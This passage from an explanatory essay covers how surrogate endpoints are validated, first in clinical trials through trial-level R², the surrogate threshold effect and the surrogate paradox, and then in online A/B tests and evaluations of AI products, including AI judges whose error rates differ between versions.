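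A surrogate's validity depends on the patients as well as the drug. A surrogate validated in people in one state of health may fail in people whose disease is more advanced or whose other risks are already under control. VESALIUS-CV was therefore worth running even though evolocumab had already worked in patients with a previous heart attack or stroke.

Genetic evidence has a mixed record. It was right about PCSK9 and, belatedly, about HDL, but it then encouraged a large effort to prevent heart attacks by lowering Lp(a), which has so far failed. A trial of an anti-inflammatory drug with genetic support failed in the same year. Inherited variants that weaken signaling by interleukin-6, an inflammatory protein, are associated with slightly less heart disease, and Novo Nordisk tested an antibody against the protein, ziltivekimab, in more than 6,300 people with atherosclerosis and kidney disease.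 *The Coronary Artery Inflammation Controversy* (Topol, 2026) reports that the drug sharply lowered two blood markers of inflammation but did not reduce heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths.

Castro thinks genetics is more useful for ruling out research directions than for finding the right ones. This makes sense because if a lifelong genetic difference in a biomarker's level doesn't affect disease, changing that level with a drug for a few years is unlikely to. Even when the lifelong difference does affect disease, a drug may come too late, change the level too little, or have other effects.

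## 1997 to 2026: criteria that compare many trials, and the surrogate paradox

The relative effect that Buyse and Molenberghs proposed in 1998 is estimated from one trial, so it cannot show whether the same ratio holds for other drugs. To find out, researchers have to collect many trials and treat each as one observation.

Fleming and DeMets's count of CD4 results in HIV trials was a crude version of this, since it recorded only whether each effect was good or bad. *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers* (Daniels and Hughes, 1997) proposed a statistical model that uses the sizes of the effects. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) developed a version that became standard in cancer research.

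### Two levels of association

The model has one equation for the surrogate S and one for the true outcome T:

S = a + αZ + e

T = b + βZ + f

Z is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for a control. The numbers a and b are the control group's averages, and α and β are the treatment effects on the surrogate and the true outcome. These four numbers can differ from trial to trial. The last terms, e and f, are how far one patient lies from the average for the same arm of the same trial. Two measures follow:

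individual-level R² = squared correlation between e and f, across patients

trial-level R² = squared correlation between α and β, across trials

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. A fuller version of the trial-level measure also uses a, but this made almost no difference in the original examples. The equations do not link the two measures, because e and f describe differences between patients on the same treatment, while α and β describe the treatment's effects.

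An R² that sounds high can still leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if all the trials are infinitely large, predicting β for a new trial leaves a variance of (1 − trial-level R²) times the variance of β, according to *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022). Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a trial-level R² of 0.75 still leaves half the standard deviation there would be without the surrogate.

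Buyse and Molenberghs's group applied the model to advanced ovarian cancer, using time to progression as a surrogate for survival. They had only four trials, so they split the two larger ones by treatment centre, giving them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. The R² was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level. They accepted the surrogate but thought it would save little time, because most patients died within a year of progression.

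In the trial of interferon for macular degeneration, vision at six months had passed the tests based on Prentice's criteria, largely because the trial was too small to reveal a failure. But when the group used the 36 centres as the units of analysis, the trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48, and the group judged both too low. Alonso and colleagues later used yes-or-no measures of vision loss and found a trial-level R² of only 0.38.

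The drawback of splitting trials into centres is that in a centre with twenty patients, luck determines most of the apparent treatment effect. The effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint are estimated from the same patients, so if the treated group happens to include several hardy people, the treatment looks good on both measures. A trial-level association between small centres may then mostly reflect the individual-level association. In one of Molenberghs's examples, from advanced colorectal cancer, the treatment had no detectable effect on progression or survival, and the R² was 0.57 at both levels, which is about what luck alone would produce. The problem is smaller in large trials, and statisticians can partly correct for it.

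### Why the two levels can disagree

Some women with breast cancer take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If no invasive cancer is left at surgery, the patient has had a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had a much lower risk of relapse, progression or death than those without one (hazard ratio 0.44, 0.39 to 0.51). But the trial-level R² was 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25), so a treatment's effect on complete responses barely predicted its effect on these later events.

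One possible reason is a direct effect of the treatment, such as a lethal side effect, as in Fleming and DeMets's diagrams. Another is that the same background factors influence both measures. A woman with a small, slow-growing tumour is more likely to have a complete response and more likely to survive, even if the response itself doesn't help her survive. Researchers can adjust only for the factors they have measured.

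Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason is that doctors react to the surrogate. If a tumour has not disappeared by surgery, the patient may get more aggressive treatment afterwards. In the KATHERINE trial, switching to a stronger treatment halved the rate of recurrence or death among patients with remaining cancer. A drug that produces fewer complete responses can therefore lead to the same survival as one that produces more, because more of its patients go on to get the stronger treatment. This can erase the trial-level association even when the surrogate is on the causal path.

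Weak statistics may also be part of the explanation. Suppose a new drug raises the complete response rate from 20% to 40%, and suppose that a complete response really does multiply a patient's risk by 0.44. At the start of follow-up, the hazard ratio between the arms would be:

(0.60 + 0.40 × 0.44) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.44) = 0.87

By the events formula used earlier for diabetes trials, a trial would need about 2,300 events to detect this with 90% power. The 12 trials averaged about 1,000 patients each, mixed tumour types and compared very different treatments. Chance would have blurred even a real relation, so complete response may still be a useful surrogate despite the R² of 0.03, but nobody has shown it to be valid at the trial level. Some of its defenders argued that the individual-level association was enough, which Buyse and colleagues reject. The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated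 approval but not for full approval.

The same article gives a more encouraging example from women with HER2-positive breast cancer, whose tumours carry large amounts of a growth-promoting protein. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In eight trials of anti-HER2 drugs, which included 21,480 patients, the correlation with survival was 0.90 among individuals, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. About a fifth of these patients relapse or die within 6 years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die, so the surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

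### The surrogate threshold effect

Doctors and regulators want to know how large an effect on the surrogate must be before they can expect patients to benefit, and they cannot get this from an R² of 0.85. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed the measure in its title, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can predict, with stated confidence, an effect on the true outcome greater than zero.

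Here are eight invented trials of related cancer drugs, all very large. Statisticians would use logarithms of hazard ratios, but percentages keep the arithmetic simple.

| Trial | Reduction in risk of progression | Reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 2% |
| C | 14% | 10% |
| D | 18% | 7% |
| E | 22% | 9% |
| F | 26% | 16% |
| G | 30% | 12% |
| H | 34% | 19% |

The best straight line through these points predicts that deaths fall by half as much as progression. The trial-level R² is 0.76. For a ninth drug that cuts the risk of progression by x%, the 95% prediction limits for the reduction in deaths are:

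0.5x ± 2.45 × 2.94 × √(1 + 1/8 + (x − 20)² ÷ 672)

The 2.94 is the typical distance of a trial from the line, and 2.45 is the multiplier for 95% confidence with eight trials. The terms after the 1 under the square root account for uncertainty about the line, which is smallest near the average trial (x = 20).

| New drug's effect on progression | Predicted effect on deaths | 95% prediction limits |
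|---|---|---|
| 12% reduction | 6% reduction | 2% increase to 14% reduction |
| 15.5% reduction | 7.8% reduction | no effect to 15.5% reduction |
| 20% reduction | 10% reduction | 2.4% to 17.6% reduction |
| 30% reduction | 15% reduction | 6.9% to 23.1% reduction |

The lower limit reaches zero at 15.5%, which is the surrogate threshold effect. A drug with a smaller effect on progression may still save lives, as the drugs in trials A, B and C did, but the surrogate alone can't show that it does. The new trial's whole confidence interval has to lie above the threshold, so a drug that cuts progression by 25%, with a confidence interval from 12% to 36%, does not pass.

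More trials would lower the threshold, but only to about 11.5% if the scatter around the line stayed the same. Scatter matters more. If each trial lay twice as far from the line, the R² would fall to 0.45 and the threshold would rise to about 35%, which is more than any of the eight drugs achieved. (A company with a record of past A/B tests can draw up the same kind of table.)

In *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) calculated thresholds from 20 trials. In early disease, where surgeons had removed the tumour, a new drug needed a hazard ratio of 0.93 or lower for disease-free survival. In advanced disease, it needed 0.86 or lower for progression-free survival.

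The figure for advanced disease depended heavily on one trial, which had only 150 patients and showed extreme benefits on both progression-free and overall survival. Excluding it lowered the correlation between effects on the two measures from 0.99 to 0.74 and moved the threshold to 0.77. Buyse and colleagues found nothing wrong with the trial and saw no justification for leaving it out. They also warned that the older chemotherapies they had analysed might be a poor guide to newer drugs such as bevacizumab.

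### What the cancer trials have found

The analyses of individual patients' data described so far, along with a later one in advanced colorectal cancer, give these trial-level results:

| Cancer | Surrogate | Trials | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, drugs before surgery | Complete response | 12 | 0.03 |
| Breast, early, HER2-positive | Disease-free survival | 8 | 0.85 |
| Colorectal, early | Disease-free survival | 10 | 0.88 |
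| Ovarian, advanced | Time to progression | 4 | 0.94 |
| Colorectal, advanced, older trials | Progression-free survival | 10 | 0.98 |
| Colorectal, advanced, later analysis | Progression-free survival | 22 | 0.46 |

The true outcome is overall survival except in the first row, where it is survival without relapse or progression.

Buyse and colleagues (2022) link the fall in R² from 0.98 to 0.46 to better treatments after progression. When patients had few options left, a drug that delayed progression also delayed death. Once other effective drugs existed, later treatment had more influence on how long patients lived. This is a good explanation, but much of the fall may be due to one extreme trial in the older analysis. Without that trial, the older R² would have been about 0.55, well within the later analysis's confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.68.

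Disease-free survival has a good record as a surrogate for overall survival in early-stage cancer. Buyse and colleagues list colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma (where the measure was relapse-free survival) among the successes. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a reanalysis of 60 lung cancer trials with 15,071 patients, found that disease-free survival was a strong surrogate in trials of chemotherapy after surgery. The two measures agree partly because both count a death as an event.

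In advanced disease, the surrogates are much weaker. Progression-free survival and tumour response (the share of patients whose tumours shrink substantially) have failed as surrogates for survival in most of the solid tumours where researchers have tested them with individual patients' data. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* reports a typical result, from 2,846 patients in 14 trials. At the individual level, the surrogates correlated moderately with survival, reaching 0.66 for whether the cancer had progressed by 12 months. At the trial level, all three surrogates tested had a low association with survival.

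Tumour response is usually a poorer surrogate for overall survival than progression-free survival is. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* covered 63 studies of 20 types of cancer and found that response had a weaker and more variable relationship with overall survival than with progression-free survival. *Validating ORR and PFS as surrogate endpoints* combined 136 studies of the most common kind of lung cancer and found that response was a poor surrogate for survival except in first-line treatment, and that progression-free survival was a modest one at best. Using response as a surrogate for progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate for overall survival, adds uncertainty at each step.

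According to *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy*, several groups have estimated how well response and progression predict survival with checkpoint inhibitors, a type of immune therapy, but none had individual patients' data. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, conclude that researchers must validate progression-free survival separately for each disease and type of treatment. Regulators are often asked to judge a new type of treatment, for which no table of past trials exists.

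Surrogates may also make drugs look more effective. In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes*, Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013) examined randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006. Trials whose main measure was a surrogate reported larger treatment effects, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46 (1.05 to 2.04). If a typical trial on patient outcomes found an odds ratio of 0.80, a typical surrogate trial would find about 0.55. Differences in the trials' risk of bias or other characteristics did not explain the gap.

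This comparison is between different trials, mostly of different drugs, so it does not show that a surrogate exaggerated any particular drug's benefit. A good surrogate can change more than the outcome it predicts, as progression does in the invented table. Journals may also have favored large effects, since a small surrogate trial needs a striking result to attract attention. The finding is still a reason not to treat the size of a surrogate effect as the size of the benefit. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* looked at drugs the FDA had approved on the basis of surrogates and found the same pattern, but only three of the later trials had measured patient outcomes.

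### The surrogate paradox

A weak surrogate leaves doctors uncertain about a treatment's effect, and in the worst case it misleads them about whether the treatment helps or harms. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) called this worst case the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is positively related to the true outcome, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse. The paper showed that this could happen even with surrogates that met several formal definitions of validity.

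In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three causes. One is that the treatment can have a direct harmful effect that outweighs its benefit through the surrogate. The liver damage in the invented example is such an effect, and so, probably, is what the CAST drugs did to hearts with a poor blood supply.

Confounding is another cause. Suppose half of the patients with some disease are robust and half are frail, and a marker is high in 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones. Among patients with a low marker, 90% of the robust and 50% of the frail survive. A high marker lowers survival by 5 percentage points in each group. Patients with a high marker are mostly robust, so their overall survival is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 45% = 77%, compared with 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% for patients with a low marker. Survival is 19 points higher with a high marker, but a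 drug that raises the marker would lower survival in both groups. Haemoglobin in kidney disease may be a real example, if thicker blood caused the harm seen when doctors raised patients' haemoglobin.

The remaining cause is a mismatch between the people whose surrogate improves and the people for whom it matters. It is harder to spot, because it needs neither a direct effect nor any confounding. Suppose that a drug acts on a marker as follows, and that it affects survival in no other way:

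| Share of patients | What the drug does to the marker | What having the marker is worth | Effect of the drug on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | They gain it | Nothing | None |
| 40% | They lose it | 20 points of survival | 20 points lower |

The share of patients with the marker rises from 40% to 60%, so the drug improves the surrogate by 20 percentage points. On average, having the marker is also good for people:

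0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8 points of survival

Multiplying the two averages predicts a benefit of 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 points. But the drug's actual effect on survival is:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−20) = −8 points

Both averages are correct. The mistake lies in multiplying them, because the people who gain the marker are not the people who need it.

Ordinary data would make the mistake more likely. Suppose survival is 70% for the sensitive 40% of patients while they have the marker, and 50% in every other case. Among untreated patients, survival is then 70% with the marker and 50% without it, which looks like a strong individual-level association. In the treated arm, survival is 50% with or without the marker. Patients with the marker therefore do worse if they are treated, which violates Prentice's independence condition. Counting deaths in both arms would expose this problem, but if the trial measured only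 the marker, the treatment would appear to work.

Such an extreme case is probably rare. This mechanism cannot reduce survival if improving the surrogate never harms anyone and the drug never makes it worse in anyone. In a milder and more plausible version, the drug improves the surrogate mainly in people who gain nothing from the improvement. Kausik Ray's suggested explanation for the pelacarsen result, that lowering Lp(a) helps only people whose other risks are uncontrolled, would be an example.

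Statisticians have looked for ways to rule the paradox out. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that researchers can test using only observed data. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* treats the paradox as a risk to estimate, on the grounds that standard validation cannot exclude it. A strong trial-level association also gives some protection, because it is based on treatments' net effects on patients, whatever caused them. But this protection extends only to drugs like those in the earlier trials. LDL had an excellent record as a surrogate with statins, for example, but torcetrapib lowered LDL and more of the patients taking it died.

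### Principal surrogacy

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed grouping patients by how the treatment would change their surrogate. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, one if treated and one if not. Both are fixed before the trial begins, like age and sex, so randomisation still makes it fair to compare treated and untreated patients who share the same pair of values.

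*Hard, harder, hardest* describes a good principal surrogate as one for which the treatment has little or no effect on the outcome of patients whose surrogate it would not change, and some effect on the outcome of the others. Causal necessity, as *Informed decision‐making* explains, is the requirement that the treatment can affect the outcome only where it affects the surrogate. Prentice's criterion instead compares patients who ended up with the same surrogate value on different treatments, and those patients may be very different people, as in the marker example.

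But nobody can observe both values for one patient. For a treated patient, researchers have to use other information to predict what the blood test would have shown without treatment, and the result depends on assumptions they cannot fully check. Vaccine trials are easier because people who have never been exposed to the germ will not develop antibodies to it on placebo, so researchers have only one value to predict.

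Causal necessity does not exclude the paradox either. In the example, the drug changes the marker in every patient, so it cannot affect anyone's survival without affecting the marker. This meets the requirement, but survival still falls by 8 points. The sorting would help only if researchers also checked whether a better surrogate went with a better outcome within each group.

### Surrogates learned from data

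Recent work constructs a surrogate from many early measurements. A formula fitted simply to predict the outcome from those measurements picks up confounding. If frail patients have more inflammation and die sooner, the formula gives inflammation a large weight whether or not reducing it helps.

Another approach is to choose a formula whose average treatment effect matches the effect on the true outcome. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, show that this is too easy. If a drug adds two months of life and happens to warm the skin by one degree, "two months per degree" matches the average perfectly. They therefore look for a formula f that minimises:

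average over patient types of (effect on the true outcome − effect on f)²

The formula has to predict the right effect for each type of patient, such as older people or those with diabetes. Skin temperature is unlikely to meet this requirement. In simulations and in data from one real experiment, the better of the paper's two methods predicted effects on the true outcome more accurately than established methods did.

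The method still assumes that, among similar patients, the early measurements capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. This is a version of Prentice's independence condition. The assumption is more plausible for twenty measurements than for one, but it fails if the treatment also affects the outcome directly, bypassing the measurements, or if the measurements only partly reflect the process that matters.

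A trained AI model's prediction can also serve as the surrogate. The FDA has accepted an AI system that scores liver biopsies for use in trials of a fatty liver disease. This is a modest step, because the system automates a measurement pathologists were already making. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) consider a bolder use, in which a model trained on untreated patients predicts heart failure from a heart tracing. Researchers would run the model on tracings from before and after treatment and take the difference between the predictions as the drug's effect.

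Even if the model is accurate for untreated patients, this works only if the drug's full effect on the risk of heart failure shows up in the tracing, in a form the model has been trained to recognize. Testing that requires outcomes from treated patients. Dean and colleagues suggest following a small number of treated patients until their true outcomes are known, measuring the model's average error on them, and correcting the overall estimate by that amount. This gives up some of the time saved, but the estimate then relies on data instead of an untestable assumption.

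Other researchers look for groups of patients in whom a surrogate works better or worse. Li and Wei (2026) object in *SurroPilot* that existing methods generally treat a surrogate's validity as a property of the whole population. Their software estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate in different subgroups. A language model helps choose variables and writes the code, while an established statistical method produces the estimates. On data from an HIV trial, the software recovered the variables that experts had chosen and found similar subgroups.

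This addresses the mismatch behind the surrogate paradox more directly than a single R² does, but it needs a lot of data. Even the whole cholestyramine trial was too small to show how much of the drug's benefit cholesterol explained, and estimates for subgroups of the men would have been less precise.

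## 2015 to 2026: short experiments on online products and AI systems

A large online company runs more than 10,000 A/B tests a year. Most last two weeks or less, but the company's goals concern the next quarter or year, so it needs to know which fast measures predict slow ones. With so many tests, it should be much better placed to learn this than cancer researchers, who have had to judge a surrogate from as few as four trials. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a workshop on this problem. Their standard example is a change to the algorithm that ranks posts. The company counts clicks, likes and return visits for seven days, and wants to know how many people will use the service daily over six months.

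### Google's advertising experiments

Google earns money when people click on the advertisements beside their search results. If it shows more of them, people click more that same day, and a short A/B test will tend to favour the change. But people who keep meeting useless advertisements learn to ignore them. Suppose that extra advertisements raise revenue by 10% at once, and that over the following months users become 12% less likely to click on any advertisement. Revenue then ends up about 3% lower than before:

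1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968

Google could not measure this learning just by running tests for longer, because the immediate effect of extra advertisements drifts with the season and with other changes to the system. Even a small drift could hide the slow change in users' habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two designs that avoid this problem.

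In one design, the test runs for months, and then both groups get the same advertisements. If the groups still click at different rates, the likely cause is what they saw during the test. However, researchers learn nothing until the end. In the other design, Google shows the extra advertisements to a new random set of users each day, for that day only, and compares them with users who have had the extra advertisements for months. Both groups get the same treatment that day, so a difference in clicking reflects habit.

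Hohnhold and O'Brien found in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that users became less willing to click on advertisements after seeing poor ones and more willing after seeing good ones. The effect was so strong on smartphones that Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years, and it reports that both users and the business benefited. The researchers also built a model that predicts the long-run effect from short-run measures of quality. They had very little data because each data point was a study of about three months, and they found changes to the page's design much harder to model.

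The music service Pandora ran a longer test, randomly assigning almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Advertising reduced listening three times as much as a one-month test would have indicated. The shorter test would have shown the right direction, but a company also needs to know the size of the effect to decide how many advertisements to play.

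### How often the direction changes

Some short tests are wrong even about whether a change helps or hurts. For a random group of users, Facebook stopped using several quality measures, including one that detects clickbait, to rank posts. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people typed more queries to complete the same task, so the number of queries in the first week might have made the change look like an improvement. These people then gradually came back less often.

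The specialists at the workshop nevertheless thought such reversals were rare but seemed common because people publish the interesting ones. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This evidence is selective, however, because companies usually end a test early if its results are very good or very bad. Most known reversals come from a few areas, such as changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests, so companies have some idea where to expect them.

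The long-run measure in most of this work is usage or revenue. That may be the true outcome for the company, but it doesn't show whether people benefit from spending more time on a service.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed a way to combine several early measures into one prediction of a slow outcome. It needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who received the treatment, their early measures S and their background characteristics X, but not the true outcome Y. The other is a set of ordinary records that contain S, X and Y, but not the treatment. Researchers use the records to learn the index:

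index(S, X) = average Y among people with early measures S and characteristics X

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the groups:

predicted effect on Y = average index if treated − average index if untreated

If the relationships are linear, the calculation only requires multiplying and adding. Suppose that in school records each extra point in maths goes with a 1 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 3 points and reading scores by 4, the predicted effect on graduation is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points.

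The prediction is correct if three assumptions hold. Treatment must be random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for people's characteristics. The early measures must meet Prentice's independence condition, so the treatment cannot affect the true outcome by another route. And people with the same early measures and characteristics must have the same average outcome in the records as in the experiment, an assumption called comparability. Researchers cannot test these assumptions with the two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the true outcome.

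The method can fail when a shop switches to clickbait. If the shop's past advertisements were informative, the people who clicked on them often went on to buy. Clickbait also attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks overestimates sales. Adding the time people spend on the shop's website to the index would probably reduce the error, since uninterested visitors tend to leave quickly.

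In the final version of the article, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. They left out the long-term outcomes from Riverside and the treatment assignments from the other three, which created two incomplete data sets of the kind the method is meant for. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and public aid, the index came close to the long-run effect in Riverside. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of a direct estimate, equivalent to making the trial about 2.4 times as large. As with Day and Duffy's cancer screening proposal, some of this precision comes from assuming independence. The researchers also needed the nine-year results to establish that six quarters were enough.

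Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library that lists, for each type of programme, the smallest set of early measures that has matched long-run results. The index is less suitable for drug trials. Margueritte and colleagues point out that it depends partly on patients' characteristics before treatment, which regulators generally do not accept in an endpoint because a company could use them to manipulate the estimated effect.

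### Netflix's check on 200 tests

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 treatment arms, to predict each arm's average daily result over 63 days. They also had the long-run results, which most users of the index lack. Their simple index used only early values of the same measure they wanted to predict.

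Decisions based on the index matched decisions based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the changes that qualified for launch on the index, 79% also qualified on the 63-day results. The index identified 65% of the changes that qualified on the 63-day results, and none of the changes it identified for launch turned out to be significantly harmful.

The 95% agreement is only slightly higher than the roughly 90% that a rule that launched nothing would have achieved, because the three percentages together imply that only about one arm in ten deserved a launch. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, and the Pandora test suggests that 63 days is too short to reveal some effects.

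The case for using the index rests more on speed. If the index misses 35% of the good changes, Netflix needs about 53% more experiments to find as many, but it could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month tests. This argument depends on Netflix having enough good ideas to test and on extra tests costing little.

Sigerson and colleagues agree that it is hard to beat an early reading of the outcome itself, but warn that an index learned from tests of one kind of change, such as notifications, may mislead in tests of another, such as rankings. An index can also stop working once people aim at it. For example, a team that knows activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 could send everyone a notification every seven days. The prediction would rise whether or not anyone became more attached to the service. The workshop concluded that companies must run at least some long experiments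 to check their surrogates.

### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Developers of AI products often run an eval before any A/B test, and a good result can tempt them to skip the A/B test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines when that is safe. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses the example of an AI customer-support agent. The eval checks whether sample replies resolve a customer's problem correctly. The company wants the customer to neither need a human nor get in touch again within seven days.

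Developers usually validate an eval by checking that its verdicts match those of human raters. Suppose an eval that checks whether a customer-service chatbot's replies are correct agrees with the raters on every reply. One new prompt raises the score by 3 points but makes the replies so long that customers give up and ask for a human. Another prompt raises the score by the same 3 points without making the replies longer, and more customers get help. The eval measures correctness accurately in both cases, but the gain in score doesn't show whether the prompt helped customers.

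Meeting Prentice's condition would not solve this. Schultzberg constructs a hypothetical set of product changes that all meet it exactly. A higher score is good for users under half of the changes and bad for them under the other half, so a change's effect on the score does not predict whether users gain or lose. Effects on the score can also predict effects on users perfectly even when every change violates the condition. A team that wants to rely on its eval therefore needs evidence of a trial-level association, with each past product change counting as one trial.

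### A rule for launching, testing or rejecting a change

The team first collects past changes with both an eval result and an A/B test result. Schultzberg's example has 200 such changes. Their true effects average 0.5 percentage points on the eval, with a variance of 4, and 0.05 points on customers, with a variance of 0.09. The R² between the two sets of true effects is 0.6.

The team cannot see the true effects, only noisy estimates of them. The eval has a standard error of 1 point, which adds 1 to the variance of 4. The A/B tests have a standard error of 0.3 points, which adds 0.09 to the variance of 0.09. Noise makes the points scatter more without strengthening the relationship, so the R² shrinks:

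share of the eval variance that is real = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

share of the A/B test variance that is real = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5

observed R² = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that saw an R² of 0.24 might discard a useful eval. Since it knows the standard errors, it can subtract the noise from the variances to estimate the true R². This works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the team scores the same conversations that it uses to measure the outcome, the corrected R² is too high, much as splitting cancer trials into small centres can inflate their R².

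For a new change, the team has only an eval result, x. If true effects follow a bell curve, the best prediction of the effect on customers is:

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The noisy eval explains 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the variance in true effects on customers, so the typical error of this prediction is 0.3 × √0.52 = 0.216 points. The team chooses to accept a 10% risk of a mistake. It launches a change if the probability of no benefit is at most 10%, rejects it if the probability of a benefit is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test. To be 90% sure of a benefit, the team needs a predicted effect of at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points, which corresponds to an eval gain of 2.94 points. It rejects a change if the eval score falls by 3.02 points or more.

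| Eval result | Predicted effect on customers | Probability of no benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Reject |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | A/B test |
| +2.94 points | +0.28 points | 10% | Launch |
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Launch |

The upper limit is a surrogate threshold effect, the measure Burzykowski and Buyse devised for drug trials. The rule launches 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so even with a fairly strong surrogate, four changes in five still need an A/B test. If the true R² were 0.3, the launch threshold would rise from 2.94 points to 4.84, and the rule would launch fewer than 3% of changes. At the original R², halving the eval's standard error would lower the threshold to 2.36 points.

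These figures assume that the team knows the relationship exactly, but in practice the team has to estimate it. Schultzberg simulated teams that aimed for at most 5% mistaken launches. The resulting rule exceeded this limit for 20% of the teams that had 100 past changes to learn from, and for 6% of those that had 400.

Mixing different kinds of change is more dangerous. Suppose that switching to a better model usually improves both the eval score and customers' experience, while rewording a prompt usually makes both worse. The two effects are then correlated across all changes, even if the score doesn't predict customers' experience within either group. Schultzberg gives an example in which R² is zero within each group but 0.81 when a team pools them. A team can avoid this by defining the groups in advance, but only if it knows they exist. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes belonged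 to an unidentified group with a weaker relationship. The estimated R² was about right, but 26% of launches brought no benefit, when the maximum was supposed to be 10%.

### When the judge is an AI model

Many evaluations use an AI model to judge the answers. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for the old and new versions, those mistakes shrink the apparent difference between the versions but do not reverse it. They can reverse it if the error rates differ.

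Suppose that 63% of the old version's answers are good and 65% of the new version's are, a true gain of 2 points. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. With the new version it makes the same mistakes on bad answers but passes only 87% of the good ones, perhaps because it dislikes their style. The pass rates are:

old version: 0.63 × 90% + 0.37 × 5% = 58.55%

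new version: 0.65 × 87% + 0.35 × 5% = 58.30%

The improvement looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Running the eval on more questions would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. AI judges are known to favour their own text, so error rates could realistically differ when a team switches models. If the team knows only that the judge's error rates differ by at most 3 points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points could be anything from a true loss of 3.8 to a true gain of 3.2.

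The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from both versions and measure the judge's errors on each. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) gives a method for combining a small set of true labels with many AI predictions. In large samples, the method is at least as precise as using those labels alone, however poor the predictions are. This corrects the eval score, but the team still has to find out whether the score predicts what happens to customers.

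### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. The analysis covers 183 headline changes, each from a separate randomised test. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The true outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

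After correction for noise, the R² was 0.023. The launch threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so no change qualified for launch and every change went to an A/B test. Both the ratings and the click rates were fairly precise, so noise was not the main problem.

The weak relationship is unsurprising, since the eval rewarded clarity and a headline can attract clicks by leaving out the point of the story. An eval aimed at clicks might have predicted them better. The test shows that the rule withholds launches when an eval has little predictive value. But because nothing was launched, the test provides no evidence on whether launches under the rule would help users, and Schultzberg has only simulations on that question.

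### Drift and random audits

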